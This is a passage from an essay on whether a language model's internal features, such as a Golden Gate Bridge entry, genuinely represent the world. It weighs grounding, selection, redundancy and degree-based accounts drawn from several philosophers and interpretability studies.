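Harding stipulates the task and concentrates on properties of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. She deliberately leaves aside whether a model's states concern anything beyond text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a version of this problem in 1990. In his example, a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up any word but will find only more words.

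Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) that a system's states are about things in the world if:

1. They stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
2. A history of selection has given them the function of carrying this information.

The causal relation can be indirect. People learn about quarks from books and diagrams, and a language model learns about bridges from the writing of people who have seen them. The bridge entry's activation on a particular sentence depends on that sentence, whatever is happening to the bridge, but the model's response to the activation depends on what the bridge is like. If the builders had painted it grey, people would have written "grey", and training would have connected the entry to "grey". The entry is therefore linked to the actual bridge mainly through the weights that determine its effects.

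For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mostly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes chatbots more helpful and accurate. They argue that states that help to produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters for success. But an entry could also persist because fine-tuning never affected it. Someone would have to show that fine-tuning kept or strengthened the entry's effects because they led to true answers. Even then, as the discussion of Williams showed, raters can reward only what they believe to be true. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where predicting legal moves favours states that track the board.

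They conclude that a model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world, and that having either isn't enough. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels. So the bridge entry's response to photographs is not, by itself, evidence that it represents the bridge.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that conditions like these are only another description of grounding, and that a description of grounding is not grounding. This is true, but a theory of digestion is not digestion either, and that is no reason to reject the theory. The conditions concern what happened to the model during training, and whether the model meets them doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

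A reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper asked how a neural network differs from an industrial controller, whose settings engineers also tune until it succeeds. For content of this basic kind there may be no difference, because the two conditions don't clearly exclude the controller.

### Five conditions from several theories

Goldstein and Levinstein don't choose between theories. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they collect five conditions and argue that language models satisfy each of them. The table gives some of their evidence and how the bridge entry does:

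| Condition | Evidence they cite | The bridge entry |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes that recover the Othello board | Yes, about which passages concern the bridge |
| The states cause behaviour | Edits to the Othello board | Yes, at least when amplified |
| They combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning | GPT-4's judgements about what counts as a mop | Untested |
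| Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent | GPT-3's grasp of colours and directions | Loosely, and only alongside other entries |
| They arose through selection | Training that reduces prediction errors | Probably |

The reasoning condition comes from Fodor, who held that representations should interact the way a person's thoughts do. In the mop study, GPT-4 was given short stories about home-made tools, and its verdicts depended more on an object's physical form than on why somebody had made it, as human subjects' verdicts did.

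The evidence in the table comes from different systems, and sometimes from behaviour alone. It shows that networks of this general kind can meet each condition, but not that any one vehicle meets all five. The bridge entry clearly meets two. Whether a single vehicle meets them all matters because Goldstein and Levinstein present several of the conditions as requirements for representation.

They also say that sparse autoencoders recover directions that the model's own computation relies on. The partly random autoencoders described earlier did nearly as well on the standard tests, which is a reason to require a separate intervention for each entry.

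Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a Roomba vacuum cleaner might meet some of them to some extent. They think language models meet them to a much higher degree. Having a mind in their sense also requires beliefs, desires and stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive.

### What content adds

All of these accounts face Ramsey's objection that content is redundant when the causes already explain the output. In 2017 he complained that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Map-like structure seemed to avoid this objection because, according to Artiga (2024), philosophers use structural representation to pick out processes that are hard to explain without representations.

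Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's complaint and tries to answer it without requiring structure. A state of a system represents a feature, on Yetman's account, if:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

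Yetman claims only that the four conditions are sufficient together, not that each is necessary. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder whatever obstacles are in its way. A description of its nerves and muscles would be different for every route, but saying that the squirrel represents where the feeder is, and wants to get there, explains all the routes.

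For the bridge entry, "this direction was active" unifies the cases just as well as "the model represented the bridge". A Greek sentence and a photograph take different paths through the early layers, but all the paths lead to the same direction in activation space. Content explains more when the vehicles differ. Longon and colleagues' paired networks arranged the same features differently, so a description of the features applies to both networks, while a description of one network's vehicles doesn't apply to the other's.

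A sceptic can still say what the networks have in common without mentioning content. In each, some state becomes active on texts about the bridge and makes certain words more likely. Similarly, optical and radioactive smoke alarms have different sensors, but both have a part that smoke switches on. Its causes and effects define that part, and the definition doesn't give it any content that could be true or false.

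But the definition must specify which effects to include, and researchers have measured only a few of the bridge entry's effects. If the entry represents the bridge, it should also help the model say what the bridge crosses, translate its name into Polish and identify the anachronism in a story set there in 1850. Attributing content to the entry lets us predict effects that nobody has tested, and those predictions may turn out wrong. A smoke alarm's sensor has only one effect to list, so saying that it "represents smoke" adds very little to saying that it "sets off the alarm".

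Feucht and colleagues' experiments on months illustrate the rule. Anyone who took the vehicle copied from "6+8=" to represent fourteen could have predicted that it would yield "February" in a question about months, which its effect on sums alone gave no reason to expect. The number circles are also relation-sensitive, but this argument doesn't depend on that, because a vehicle that worked like a name, with a stored list of facts attached, could pass the same test. In the studies above, nobody copied the bridge entry between tasks in this way.

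### Mistakes and their repair

Content also helps explain errors. Suppose again that the model places the Lisbon bridge in San Francisco. A complete record of the multiplications and additions behind this answer would contain no mistake. To find what went wrong, a researcher has to compare some internal state with the way things are. Perhaps the bridge entry was active on a picture of a different bridge. Or perhaps it was inactive, as it should have been, and later layers guessed San Francisco because the picture showed a bay. The model gives the same answer either way, but turning the entry down would help only in the first case.

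In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One hypothesis is that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes label the word a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The hypothesis also gives us reason to expect BERT to have trouble with other nouns that look like verbs, which a record of the arithmetic for this one sentence would not.

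Yetman doubts that content explains success and failure directly. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. These examples are a good reason not to infer accurate content from success alone. They are a weaker objection to Harding, whose test changes one state and leaves its consumers unchanged.

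The argument from error answers the objection that content explains nothing, but it doesn't exclude thermostats, since the thermostat in the patch of sunlight made the same kind of mistake that neural networks make. The argument from untested effects does better, because the content of a strip with only one effect predicts very little. But it makes the difference between thermostats and neural networks one of degree, which is unwelcome to Ramsey because he wants a clear answer to whether a state functions as a representation.

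### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz accept that understanding comes in degrees and divide it into three tiers. *Conceptual understanding* connects different manifestations of one thing, and the bridge entry is their leading example. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features with one another, so that a model links Michael Jordan to basketball and can keep track of changing facts. The small network reached *principled understanding* when it stopped relying on memorised sums and began to add by rotation.

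A detector can therefore have a place on the scale without being a map. To count the bridge entry, Beckmann and Queloz check that it responds when the bridge comes up, reaches its strongest activations only then, and affects the output. A smoke alarm's sensor might pass the same three checks for smoke. The bridge entry differs in the variety of its inputs, since "the coloured bridge in SF" and a photograph of the bridge have little else in common.

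Beckmann and Queloz also point out that a model learns a distinction only if it improves the output. If distinguishing the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge never helped the model predict the next word, it would not learn to tell them apart. This is close to Dretske's idea of recruitment, though they use the point to explain understanding rather than content.

The scale doesn't settle Ramsey's question, since he could accept all three tiers and say they rank relays by usefulness. But it does show what evidence would move a feature up a tier. To raise the bridge entry to the second tier, researchers would need to find how the model connects that feature to separate features for San Francisco, suspension bridges and the colour orange. Beckmann and Queloz think that even models with all three kinds of understanding would differ radically from people, partly because the models run several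 mechanisms in parallel. They would rather investigate how these models work than decide whether the models understand.

### A useful manner of speaking

Another option is to keep the word "represents" but give up the claim that it names a special kind of state. Harding says her own approach may be a form of representational pragmatism, on which researchers need a principled way to identify and manipulate representations even if no model's states have meaning independently of its users. She also mentions a more sceptical option, an error theory, on which talk of representation in these models is misleading. Researchers could still explain the arithmetic on vectors or describe which outputs follow which inputs, but there would be no level in between at which the model processes information about bridges.

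Feucht and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with an error theory about the number circles, because a description at that middle level predicted what would happen when activations were moved between tasks. The evidence for the bridge entry is more limited, so an error theory about that entry could still be right.

Pragmatism is harder to refute, and in practice it may differ little from the view it replaces. If the only test of a label is whether it helps people predict and change the model, a label that passes Harding's three tests is as good as any. The two views disagree about cases like the thermostat. A pragmatist can decide by convenience whether to call the strip a representation, whereas Ramsey and his opponents both think that one side is wrong about the strip. Pragmatism also makes it harder to say why it matters whether the entry's content is "the passage concerns the bridge"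 or "the bridge", unless the two lead to different predictions. One way to find out whether they do would be to replace the entry's contribution with that of an entry for Tower Bridge.

### Content and consciousness

Some philosophers hold that a state is genuinely about something only if it belongs to a conscious mind, or that whether it is about anything depends on what it is like to be in it. For them, a feature that passed every test above would be a useful state of a machine, but whether it had genuine intentionality, or "aboutness", would remain open. Goldstein and Levinstein set such theories aside because it is hard to say whether an AI could have such experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The first commenter on their summary denies that causal relations, however elaborate,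 could ever amount to meaning, and compares a language model to a thermometer. Experiments on activations can't help settle that disagreement, because both sides could accept all the results. The tests can establish content only in the sense cognitive scientists use when they say that a rat's place cells represent places, without first asking whether the rat is conscious of them.
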